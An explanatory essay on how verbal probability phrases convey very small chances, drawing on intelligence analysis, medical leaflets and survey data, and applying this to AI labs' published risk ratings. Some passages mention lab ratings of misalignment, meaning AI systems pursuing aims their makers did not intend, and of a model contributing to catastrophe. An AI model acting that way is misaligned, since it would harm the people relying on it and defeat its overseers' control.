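# How AI systems and AI labs should express very small probabilities in words

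## What goes wrong when a very small chance is put into words?

People mostly state chances in words. A doctor calls a side effect rare, and an engineer says that a bridge is very unlikely to fail. Psychologists call such expressions verbal probabilities. They work well enough for tomorrow's rain but much worse for events with a chance below one in a hundred, because English has few everyday words for chances that small, and those chances can differ from one another by a factor of a million or more.

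A speaker can call both a 1-in-100 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance "very unlikely", although the first is 10,000 times the second. If a million people each ran a 1-in-100 chance of some injury, about 10,000 of them would suffer it, compared with about one person at 1 in a million. An official definition of the phrase does not necessarily help. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the scientists who write the UN climate panel's reports, defines "very unlikely" as any probability from 0 to 10%, which includes both chances. Both also fit "exceptionally unlikely", the lowest term on the panel's list, which covers 0 to 1%.

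### False alarm and false reassurance

A reader is falsely alarmed if they take a chance to be much larger than the speaker meant or the evidence supports, and falsely reassured if they take it to be much smaller.

Medicine leaflets can alarm patients needlessly by calling a side effect "rare". *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reproduces European Commission guidelines from 1998 that define a "rare" side effect as one affecting between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. The review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a trial with 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Some read that inflammation of the pancreas was a "rare" side effect, and others read the figure, 0.04%. Patients who saw the word put the chance at 18.0% on average, about 450 times too high. Those who saw the figure answered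 2.1%, still about 50 times too high, so the word does not account for all of the overestimate.

It is also unclear how frightened people are when they write "18%" on a form. *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples' side-effect…* reports a survey of 1,003 adults in England, of whom only 5.8% thought that a "rare" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them. They saw the word with its numerical range, which may have calmed them, but the result is a reason not to read the trial's percentages as a direct measure of alarm.

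Numbers can also cause false alarms, and false alarms can do harm. Büchter and colleagues recount that in 1995, letters to British doctors and press stories reported that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. The absolute increase was as small as 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

Telling a woman that she is at "low risk" of breast cancer may falsely reassure her. In focus groups for *Introducing a low-risk breast screening pathway into the NHS Breast Screening Programme*, staff from the English programme feared that some women would hear "no risk", ignore symptoms and skip later appointments. This was the staff's expectation, not a measurement of what women understood.

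A graver case comes from the Italian town of L'Aquila, where a panel of experts in 2009 judged a major earthquake unlikely after a series of small tremors. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, officials then told a press conference that the scientists thought no major earthquake was on the way. Even before the experts met, one official had told the media that the tremors posed "no danger". About a week later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Forces Geologists to Rethink Risk* reports that prosecutors argued the officials' statements had persuaded residents to stay. A court convicted six scientists, but an appeal court later cleared them. "Unlikely" may well have been a fair description of the chance, but the message that reached the public left out the small possibility that the word allows.

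The choice of word can itself cause trouble. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, researchers gave people a set of frequencies and asked them to pick the term from the European guidelines that suited each one. Only 24% picked "rare" for 1 in 4,000, although that is the guidelines' term for it. Another 34% picked "uncommon", which the guidelines reserve for side effects at least four times as frequent. A writer who follows the guidelines would therefore describe this frequency with a word that most readers would not choose.

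The problems above concern communication between speaker and reader. Whether the speaker had the chance right is a separate question of calibration, the agreement between stated chances and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ten of them. A reader can understand a badly calibrated speaker perfectly and still come away with a false picture. And nobody can score a forecast of "unlikely" until someone says what number the word stands for. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the US Director of National Intelligence's rules for intelligence analysts, address both problems: a judgment counts as accurate only if the customer receives the message the analyst meant to send, and clear wording lets anyone check the judgment later.

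### Probability, risk and confidence

"Low" can describe a probability or a risk. Probability is the chance that an event happens. Risk, in the technical sense, also counts how bad the event would be; Mastrandrea and colleagues call it "a function of probability and consequence". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1-in-10 chance of an accident that would kill ten people then gives one expected death, while a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million gives a hundred. The second accident is a thousand times less probable, but by this measure its risk is a hundred times greater. Someone who calls it "low risk" because it will probably never happen is ignoring how many people it would kill.

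Confidence is a judgment about how good the evidence is. Anyone who can count the possible combinations can work out that a lottery ticket has, say, a 1-in-14-million chance of winning the jackpot, and can hold that figure with high confidence. An engineer might give the same figure for the failure of a machine that nobody has yet switched on, but confidence in that figure should be low. The climate panel grades its confidence from "very low" to "very high", and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting those grades as probabilities.

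People ignore these distinctions in ordinary speech. In the breast-screening clinic, "low risk" means a low probability of cancer, not a milder cancer. Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, points out in *Looking at the Fine Print* that people use "confident" as a synonym for "likely". Suppose an expert writes, "We have low confidence that this system could help someone build a weapon." The expert may mean that the tests were too limited to settle the question. A reader who takes "low confidence" to mean "improbable" will be reassured that the system probably could not help.

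This confusion has affected American intelligence reports. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the war, was among those that stated confidence without explaining what it meant, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring intelligence agencies to review how well their products express uncertainty and confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

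### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

The classic account of this problem comes from Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA from 1950 to 1967. According to a CIA essay on his career, he has the best claim to be the founder of intelligence analysis as a profession. In March 1951 the office where he worked issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. The crucial wording, recorded in the declassified CIA briefing paper *Yugoslavia*, was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility".

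Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that, a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent said his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean odds "very considerably lower". Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had meant by the phrase. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between. This disturbed Kent more than the chairman's misreading did, because the Board had agreed on the wording without agreeing on how likely an attack was.

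The phrase stayed in use after this discovery. About six weeks later the agencies revisited the question, and CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951) repeated "serious possibility" and gave it "added emphasis". It also stated that events so far did not appear to warrant the conclusion that an attack would take place. A reader who had put the odds at 20% and one who had put them at 65% could each have found support in the review. No invasion came in 1951, but a single outcome cannot show whose odds were best.

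Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer and colleague on the Board, first tried to assign odds to each of eleven phrases. They gave up because intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and the words could not have conveyed them anyway. On the second attempt, they started from the numbers and kept only five grades. The last column of the table below shows the range that each "give or take" implies.

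| Phrase | Central value | Give or take about | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

Sherman Kent's "Words of Estimative Probability" reserves "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. Analysts were to use the word without an adjective. "Serious possibility" broke that rule because "serious" implies some level of odds without stating it.

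Kent did not follow his own figures exactly. His chart puts "probably not" and its synonym "unlikely" at 30%, but his note to readers explains "unlikely" as a chance of about one in four. He also explains "almost certain not" as "five percent or less", though the chart has 7%. These differences are small for the questions he cared about. The gap at the bottom of the chart matters more for anyone concerned with tiny chances. The lowest grade ends at 2%, and the only term below it is "impossibility", at 0%, so the chart has no phrase for a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The current American scale has much the same limit, with a lowest band of 1 to 5%.

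The estimates that shook Kent ranged from 20% to 80%, a factor of four, but people can correctly use "very unlikely" for chances that differ by a factor of 10,000. His story is good evidence that experts can agree on words while disagreeing on odds. But everyone involved thought the event had at least a one-in-five chance, so it isn't evidence of how far readers diverge when the chance is a thousand times smaller.

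The chart did not catch on either. Kent divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who wanted fixed meanings, and "poets", who thought that language about human affairs could convey only a general sense and that a chart would give it a bogus precision. He had little patience with the poets, but he conceded that there are probably as many of them among readers as among writers, and he had no answer to the problem that such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses a word. Faced with indifference and some ridicule, and with Foster gone, he gave up on printing the chart in the back of every estimate. David Wark, whose survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement about the rest.

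Kent also suspected that vague wording was useful to the people who wrote the estimates. He observed that when a judgment is hard, writers use a phrase that seems to convey something definite and yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility". An author who writes "serious possibility", for example, can claim to have been right whether or not the event happens.

### Why the wording matters for AI

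Companies that build advanced AI now publish verbal ratings of the chance that their systems will contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would help bring about a catastrophic outcome. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August the company had raised its broader rating for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell from the words "very low" and "low" alone whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

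These ratings also give a level of risk without showing how strong the evidence for it is. In February, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support the rating. This criticism is about confidence, and the risk could still be exactly as low as Anthropic thought. In August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the same category "low" with noticeably less conviction, which the word alone does not show.

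AI models also put chances into words. More than a billion people use them, and many of their questions are ones they would once have asked a doctor or looked up in a leaflet, such as whether two drugs are safe together or whether a lump is likely to be cancer. A model that answers "rare" when the figure is 1 in 2,500 will give much the same answer each time it is asked, which may lead some users to expect the worst and others to ignore a symptom.

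## What numbers do people attach to words for small chances?

When people put a percentage on a phrase such as "unlikely" or "almost no chance", they typically choose a number between 2% and 20%. Even 2% is twenty times the highest chance that the European guidelines call "rare", and 20,000 times one in a million. But most surveys gave people no practical way to choose a number between 0 and 1%, so the results don't show how much lower some would have gone.

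### How the surveys work

The simplest method is to show people a phrase and ask for the single number that fits it best. The researcher learns how much their answers differ, but not how vague the phrase seems to each person. To measure vagueness, the researcher can ask each person for a range, or ask them to rate how well each of several numbers fits the phrase.

Researchers can also reverse the task by naming a number and asking which phrases suit it. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, asked people for the best number for a phrase, the range of acceptable numbers, and the phrases that match a given number. The results agreed closely, so the choice of method seems to matter little across most of the scale. However, the reversed task used only multiples of 5%, from 5% to 95%, so it didn't test which phrases people would use for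 a 1% chance.

Researchers must also decide whether to show a phrase alone or in a sentence. People who see only the phrase may imagine a situation for it, which affects the number they give. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, therefore wrote bland sentences about unnamed hotels, plans and sports teams, hoping that readers would have no strong expectations about them.

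### The older studies

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) asked 188 people to put numbers on 41 words and phrases. On average, people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. If the two phrases were symmetric, "quite unlikely" would have been at 21%, so a writer can't work out how readers interpret a low phrase by subtracting the number for its opposite from 100%. "Likely" and "unlikely" are also asymmetric. They averaged 72% and 18% in the 1967 study, and 75% and 16% when Willems and colleagues surveyed Dutch speakers half a century later.

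*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) is the standard reference for the average probabilities people attach to such words. It combines results for 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, doctors, science writers and others. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. The lowest averages were 1%, for "never" and "impossible". Among phrases containing the word "probability", such as "very low probability", the lowest average was 6%.

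Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule for "very": it moves a phrase about half of the remaining distance towards 0 or 100%. If "unlikely" means 18%, "very unlikely" should mean about 9%. If the rule held for repeated use, it would take eighteen "verys" to bring "unlikely" below one in a million, so a single "very" does little to convey a chance several orders of magnitude smaller than the plain word suggests.

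"Possible" did not fit the pattern. Some people take it literally, to mean any chance above zero, while others hear "barely possible" and think of rare events. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe the answers as split between figures near zero and near 50%. A warning that a disaster is "possible" could alarm one reader and reassure another, which supports Kent's view that the word should not carry any odds.

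Mosteller and Youtz thought the averages were steady enough that they might serve as a basis for fixed official meanings. Willems and colleagues concluded the opposite from their survey of 881 Dutch speakers, where answers for most of the 29 phrases spread over 30 to 40 percentage points. The findings are compatible because two large groups can have nearly the same average for "unlikely" even if the people within each group disagree widely. But a writer's message goes to individual readers, so this disagreement matters. Statistical training did not help much either. People who regularly did statistics disagreed widely among themselves, as did people who did not, and the two groups' averages were never more than four points apart.

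### CAPphrase

The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since collected a much larger set of answers through an online quiz. He writes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that the biggest openly available dataset he had found before then covered just over a hundred people. His own dataset, CAPphrase, has over 150,000 judgments from more than 5,000 people. Each person compared ten pairs of phrases, choosing the one that conveyed the higher probability, and then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases in random order.

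Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulates the raw answers of 5,174 participants. The table below lists the seven lowest phrases. The median is the middle answer, and the last column leaves out roughly the lowest and highest tenths of answers.

| Phrase | Median | Mean | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 3.9% | 1–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 9.2% | 1–20% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 8.7% | 1–20% |
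| Little chance | 10% | 11.7% | 5–20% |
| Chances are slight | 10% | 13.0% | 5–25% |
| Improbable | 10% | 13.4% | 1–30% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 19.0% | 5–30% |

Thimons concludes that people agree well about phrases at the extremes of the scale and disagree more about those in the middle, such as "realistic possibility". Willems and colleagues also found the most agreement on words such as "never" and "always". Both are right if disagreement is measured in percentage points. The middle 80% of answers span nine points for "almost no chance" and 25 for "likely".

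For small chances of serious harm, though, the ratio between two answers matters more than the gap in points. The middle answers for "likely" run from 60% to 85%, so the high reading is about 1.4 times the low one. The ratio is ten for "almost no chance" and twenty for "highly unlikely". By this measure, the phrases at the bottom of the scale are among the least reliable in the dataset. If a company told a million customers that an injury was "highly unlikely", a reader at the low end of the range would expect 10,000 injuries and a reader at the high end would expect 200,000.

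A few of the high answers are probably slips. Kucharski notes in *CAPphrase* that some people may have misread "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", and before his analysis he removed any answer more than four standard deviations (a common measure of spread) from the phrase's mean. Applied to the raw figures for "highly unlikely", that rule would remove only answers above about 59%, so it would exclude the obvious misreadings but keep a sincere answer of 30%. Such slips raise the mean but barely change the median, so the median is safer to quote.

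The participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, and Thimons notes that they were also highly educated. Many may deal with probabilities at work. The general public's answers could well vary more. Within the sample, however, background made little difference. Kucharski estimates that, other things being equal, an American's answer is about 1.03 times a Briton's, which is a tiny difference compared with a twentyfold spread in answers for a single phrase.

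The paired comparisons used no numbers. Nobody rated "almost no chance" as more probable than "will happen", while "could happen" and "might happen" split people almost evenly. Such comparisons can rank phrases, but they can't show whether one phrase means half the chance of another or a thousandth of it.

### Rounding

More than half of the percentages in CAPphrase were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. One person in five rounded every answer. Willems and colleagues also saw peaks at multiples of 10, even though their participants moved a slider instead of typing a number.

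Rounding distorts small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. If someone thinks "likely" means 73% and writes 75%, the figure rises by less than 3% of its value. If they think a "remote chance" means 3% and write 5%, it rises by two thirds, and if they have one in a thousand in mind, 5% is fifty times the intended figure. Someone who rounds everything to the nearest ten can describe a small chance only as 0 or 10%.

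Six of the seven medians in the table are multiples of 5, as we would expect if people were choosing from a few round numbers. "Highly unlikely" and "remote chance" share a median of 5%, but readers may still distinguish between them, since 5% may be the nearest round number for both. Someone with only a vague sense of what "remote" means may also choose 5% because a more precise answer seems unjustified, rather than out of carelessness.

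### The response floor

A survey's response floor is the smallest non-zero chance it allows. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the floor is 1%. A person who takes a phrase to mean 1 in 1,000 and a person who takes it to mean 1 in a billion must both write either 0 or 1. Zero would mean the event cannot happen, and 1% would be ten times too high for the first person and ten million times too high for the second. The researcher cannot tell from either answer which of the two meanings a person had in mind.

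CAPphrase participants could enter any number from 0 to 100%, though it is unclear from Kucharski's description whether they could use decimals. At least nine in ten answered 1% or more even for "almost no chance", the lowest phrase on the list. They may have thought that the phrase describes events that happen at least once in a hundred times, or they may have assumed, as most people do when asked for a percentage, that the answer should be a whole number.

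Averages make the problem worse. If 99 people out of 100 take a phrase to mean one in a million and the last one writes 50%, the mean is just over 0.5%, about 5,000 times what nearly everyone understood. Mosteller and Youtz's 1% for "never" could have arisen this way, from a few high answers among many zeros. It could also reflect loose everyday speech, in which a person who "never" eats breakfast occasionally does. Mosteller and Youtz knew that the reporting scale also affects the figures for extreme expressions.

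Like earlier studies of people, recent studies of AI models often use scales too coarse to record very small chances. Petridis and colleagues ask 19 language models for whole numbers from 0 to 100 and compare the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) uses a human benchmark that combines several studies, including Lichtenstein and Newman's and one that used a seven-point scale. The paper converts the seven points evenly into probabilities, which makes the lowest point 0 and the next about 17%. Such benchmarks can show whether a model uses "unlikely" roughly as people do, but not whether it distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million.

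### Studies that went below one per cent

Some medical researchers have used finer scales, because many side effects are rarer than 1 in 100. In the English survey described in the previous section, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017, *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*) asked participants to imagine a leaflet stating, for example, that nausea is "rare", and to estimate how many people out of 10,000 would get it. They chose 10,000 so that nobody would need to give an answer smaller than one person. This lowered the floor from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

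With the lower floor, about 30% of participants took "rare" to mean no more than 10 people in 10,000, or 0.1%. On a whole-number percentage scale, they would all have had to answer 0 or 1. Surveys with a floor of 1% therefore probably miss some readers who understand phrases for small chances as writers intend.

Most participants still put the phrases above their official ranges, 70% for "rare" and 88% for "very rare". Officially, "very rare" means no more than 1 in 10,000, so only 0 or 1 counted as correct, and even an answer of 2 counted as an overestimate. But many answers were much higher. Depending on which low-probability phrase they were given, between 62% and 77% of people put the chance of mild side effects at 11 to 1,000 in 10,000, which is at least 11 times the official limit for "very rare".

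Webster and colleagues also found that people barely distinguished between phrases for low probabilities. The researchers tested "rare", "very rare" and "extremely rare", and similar series using "unlikely" and "low chance", and the answers followed nearly the same pattern for all of them. They infer that readers reduce every such phrase to either "likely" or "not likely". If so, a writer gains almost nothing by changing "very unlikely" to "extremely unlikely".

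The CAPphrase results are less bleak, since the medians fall from 20% for "unlikely" to 5% for "highly unlikely" and 2% for "almost no chance". The datasets may conflict partly because of how Webster and colleagues grouped their answers. One of their bands runs from just over 1% to 10%, so it would include the CAPphrase medians for "almost no chance", "highly unlikely" and "improbable". The samples may matter too, because the English survey matched the working-age population much better than Kucharski's volunteers did. Readers probably do notice an added "highly" or "extremely", but neither dataset suggests that it lowers most readers' estimates by a factor of ten.

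The answer options in a survey can affect the numbers people give more than the phrase does. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands words for probability. Across seven of them, "rare" averaged 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0 to 80%. In one survey covered by the review, Graham and colleagues (2009) asked 262 women attending check-ups after breast cancer to choose from a list of chances ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Of these women, 58% chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare".

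The same word came out at 10% in one set of studies and at 0.01% in another, a thousandfold difference. The women may have differed from other participants, but the form's answer options are the more obvious explanation. Nobody could give an answer above 1%, so the survey could not have detected the overestimates that other researchers kept finding. Seeing only small chances on the list could also have led the women to assume the answer was small. Andreadis and colleagues left the result out of their average for these reasons. Oddly, fewer women chose 1 in 10,000 for "very rare" (51%) than for "rare", which also supports leaving the result out.

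Webster and colleagues point to an opposite bias in their own survey, since earlier research suggests that people overestimate more when they can write any number than when they choose from a few options. Neither format reveals a "true" number that readers already have in mind. Many people may have no number for "rare" until someone asks, and then work one out from cues in the form.

Giving people the number and asking for the word avoids this difficulty, because they don't have to produce a tiny figure. *Risk communication in clinical trials* did this with the five European side-effect terms. For a frequency of 1 in 200, officially "uncommon", 45% of participants chose "common". For 1 in 20,000, 42% chose "very rare", which was the correct term and the lowest available. Most participants therefore described a chance of 0.005% with a word that the guidelines reserve for something more frequent.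 Because there were only five terms, the experiment could not show whether people would describe one in a million differently.

Writers often use stronger expressions for risks of that size. CAPphrase includes "remote chance", but its median of 5% is far too high for such risks. Neither CAPphrase nor the study by Webster and colleagues included "negligible" or "vanishingly small". The closest phrase in that study was "extremely rare", but participants answered on a scale of 10,000 people, so someone who took the phrase to mean one in a million would most likely have written 0 or 1, just like someone who took it to mean 1 in 10,000.

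## Why does the same word mean a different chance in a different setting?

Most of the surveys above showed people a phrase by itself or in a neutral sentence. In a real message, a particular speaker uses the phrase about a particular event, and both the speaker and the event can change the number readers attach to it. Phrases that readers give similar numbers can also lead them to act differently. Nearly all the experiments on these effects used chances of 5% or more, so applying their results to a 1-in-10,000 chance is extrapolation.

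### Severity

People tend to take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which psychologists call the severity effect. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) traced differences in how people read such words partly to the severity of the event and partly to its base rate, meaning how often people think it happens. It also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained.

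Severity and base rate are hard to separate because serious illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones. A patient who hears that cancer is "possible" may think of a higher number than for a cold because cancer is more severe, or a lower one because it is rarer. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* describes an experiment in which students read forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was to begin with. The number they gave for "possible", and for stronger words such as "usually", rose steeply with the base rate. The experiment gives less reason to expect the same shift for "rarely" or "improbable".

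Readers have no record of past catastrophes caused by AI from which to take a base rate, so they rely on what they already believe about AI. Someone who expects disaster may well read "possible" very differently from someone who thinks the idea is absurd.

Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), held the base rate constant by comparing deafness with insomnia, each with an incidence of about 4% in France. They asked 810 people to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from each condition soon. Participants rated how well each of ten percentages, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The best-fitting percentage averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia.

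The effect is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and would probably have been smaller if the researchers had kept the 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news. The scale also started at 10%, so nobody could report a lower chance, which may help explain why the averages are so high for a word as weak as "possibly".

In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner also held the base rate constant and still found that people read the same words as a higher chance when the outcome was worse. They discuss the explanation that it makes sense to lean towards the higher number when underestimating a risk would do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who underestimates the chance of a flood may drown, while someone who overestimates it may only waste an afternoon moving furniture. Weber and Hilton had suggested a simpler explanation, that severe events draw attention to higher probabilities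 because they are worrying.

The evidence counts against arousal as an explanation for the severity effect. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that high stakes make people feel aroused and that they mistake this feeling for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and when they pooled the data, the evidence favoured no effect. This doesn't show that the severity effect itself is absent.

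### Politeness

Bonnefon and Villejoubert's explanation is that people often use words of uncertainty to be tactful. For example, "you might be misinformed" can be a gentle way of saying "you're wrong". The researchers cite a count of American conversation in which 39% of probability terms served this purpose. A patient who knows the habit may hear "you will possibly go deaf" as bad news the doctor is trying to soften.

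The researchers therefore asked participants why the doctor had said "possible". When the condition was deafness, 60% thought he was being tactful, compared with 17% when it was insomnia. Participants who thought he was being tactful about deafness put the chance at 74% on average, while those who thought he was uncertain put it at 55%.

This difference is large enough to account for the whole severity effect in the experiment. If only 17% of participants had interpreted the word as tact when it referred to deafness, the average estimate for deafness would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who interpreted the word as plain uncertainty for both conditions gave averages of 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia. This is a problem for the explanation based on harm, since going deaf would have been just as bad for these people as for everyone else.

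But participants gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's motive. Some may have chosen a high number for another reason and then decided he was being tactful. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to interpret the doctor as tactful or uncertain, so the experiment can't rule this out.

Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, writes that doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Other experiments suggest that people soften bad news in different ways. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (2023), speakers spontaneously used the signals that usually precede an unwelcome answer, but did not add explicit hedges. A second group rated the messages, and the softening did not change the meaning they perceived. Clelland's doctoral thesis also found that speakers with threatening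 news were subtly indirect and did not rely on words such as "possibly", although they used "some" or "many" to play down the likelihood.

A listener who hears "possibly" as a softened "probably" may therefore be correcting for softening that the speaker didn't do. But there is less evidence about speakers than about listeners. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, almost all earlier research was on listeners.

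A company reporting on its own product has different motives from a family doctor. Readers who suspect it of protecting its reputation may raise their estimate of the chance, as the patients did. Others may lower their estimate because they think the company is mentioning a remote danger only to avoid blame later. The experiments were about doctors and patients, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

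### Direction

A phrase can direct readers' attention to why an event might happen or why it might not, whatever number it suggests. Teigen calls this the phrase's directionality, and he and Wibecke Brun test it by asking people to complete a sentence. People usually complete "There is a chance of a flood, because…" with a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain, and "It is unlikely that there will be a flood, because…" with a reason not to, such as a dry year.

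Whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't affects the advice people give. In an experiment Teigen and Brun published in 1999, participants read about Marianne, who was considering a new and controversial treatment for migraine. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said they would recommend it, compared with a third of those told this was "quite uncertain". The researchers took both phrases to mean a chance of 30–35%. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

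The choice between negative and positive wording also affects how people respond to danger. In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon* (Juanchich, 2020), players of a computer game had to decide whether to evacuate an area. They were less likely to leave when told that a landslide was "unlikely" (negative wording) than when told that it had "a small probability" (positive wording). Players found the negative wording more useful for making a decision, but they trusted the positive wording more and put less blame on its writers after a wrong decision.

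In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested four phrases on 301 people in Britain. The middle columns of the table below show the average number people gave for each phrase and the share who completed a sentence about a flood with a reason why the flood might not happen. The last column comes from a task about sea levels, explained in the next part of this section.

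| Phrase | Mean estimate | Gave a reason against | Chose a value outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 18.7% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% | 23% |

The differences between the mean estimates could easily be due to chance, but the difference in direction is large. A second experiment with 481 people found a similar split: 97% gave a reason against the flood happening for "unlikely", compared with 20% for "a small possibility", even though the average estimate for "unlikely" was slightly higher.

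"The likelihood is low" contains no "not" or "un-", but it draws attention to the event not happening almost as strongly as "unlikely" does. Word order may be the reason. Teigen suggests, from informal observation, that "the probability is small" stresses the smallness, whereas "a small probability" is still a probability. If so, "the risk is very low" would be more reassuring than "there is a very low risk".

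Readers also draw conclusions about the speaker. In another of these experiments, 802 people read a statement from the UN climate panel about the chance of global warming reaching 3°C. When the panel called this "unlikely", they thought 42 out of 100 scientists would agree, compared with 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". One likely reason is that people often use "unlikely" to contradict someone. In an earlier study, people tended to call a 30% chance "unlikely" if another speaker had just said 50%, but "a chance" if the other speaker had said 10%.

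The wording's effect on worry is less consistent. The 802 readers were about equally concerned whichever wording they saw, and one commented that the negative version could cause alarm because it sounded like a denial. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". A company can't rely on the word "unlikely" to calm its readers.

A phrase's direction even influences who gets the credit afterwards. Teigen's lecture on his career, *The two faces of probability* (2025), describes two forecasters. One says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20, and the other says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a separate group learned that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right.

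### "Not negligible", "cannot be ruled out" and "no evidence of"

Warnings about AI often combine the phrases tested in these experiments or use different ones. In "very low but not negligible", the rating that Anthropic gave one of its models, the first half directs readers' attention away from the event and the second half discourages them from dismissing it. None of the experiments above tested a phrase that changes direction halfway, so they don't show which half readers would remember or act on.

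The second half also sets no clear lower limit, because whether a chance is small enough to neglect depends on what is at stake. "Very low" sets no clear upper limit either, especially since students and even doctors take "low risk" to mean a 5–10% chance, according to Teigen's review.

The same review lists "cannot be ruled out" among phrases too indeterminate to be useful. The phrase is literally true of any event with a chance above zero. Despite the "cannot", it probably draws attention to the possibility that the event will happen, because the natural way to complete "An attack cannot be ruled out, because…" is with a reason why one might happen. A tester might also use the phrase either after finding worrying signs or after running tests too weak to settle the question. A reader who assumes the tester found worrying signs when the tests were only inconclusive will be falsely alarmed.

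"No evidence of" describes what a search found and gives no probability, but it sounds like a reason to think the event won't happen. If an AI system fails dangerously once in every 100 uses on average, it has an 82% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. The tester could then truthfully report "no evidence of dangerous failures", and readers who took this to mean "almost no chance" would be falsely reassured.

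### Extreme outcomes

Many outcomes vary in size, such as how far the sea rises or how many people an accident kills. In these cases, people may use a probability word to indicate where an outcome falls in the range of possible sizes, with little regard to how probable it is.

In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) showed 50 people charts of outcomes, such as how long each laptop battery in a sample had lasted. The batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, with most near the middle. Participants then completed the sentence "It is possible that the battery will last … hours", and similar sentences about a diet and about jeans shrinking in the wash. Between 73% and 77% chose the highest value on the chart. In experiments of this kind, only about 5–10% of cases reach that value.

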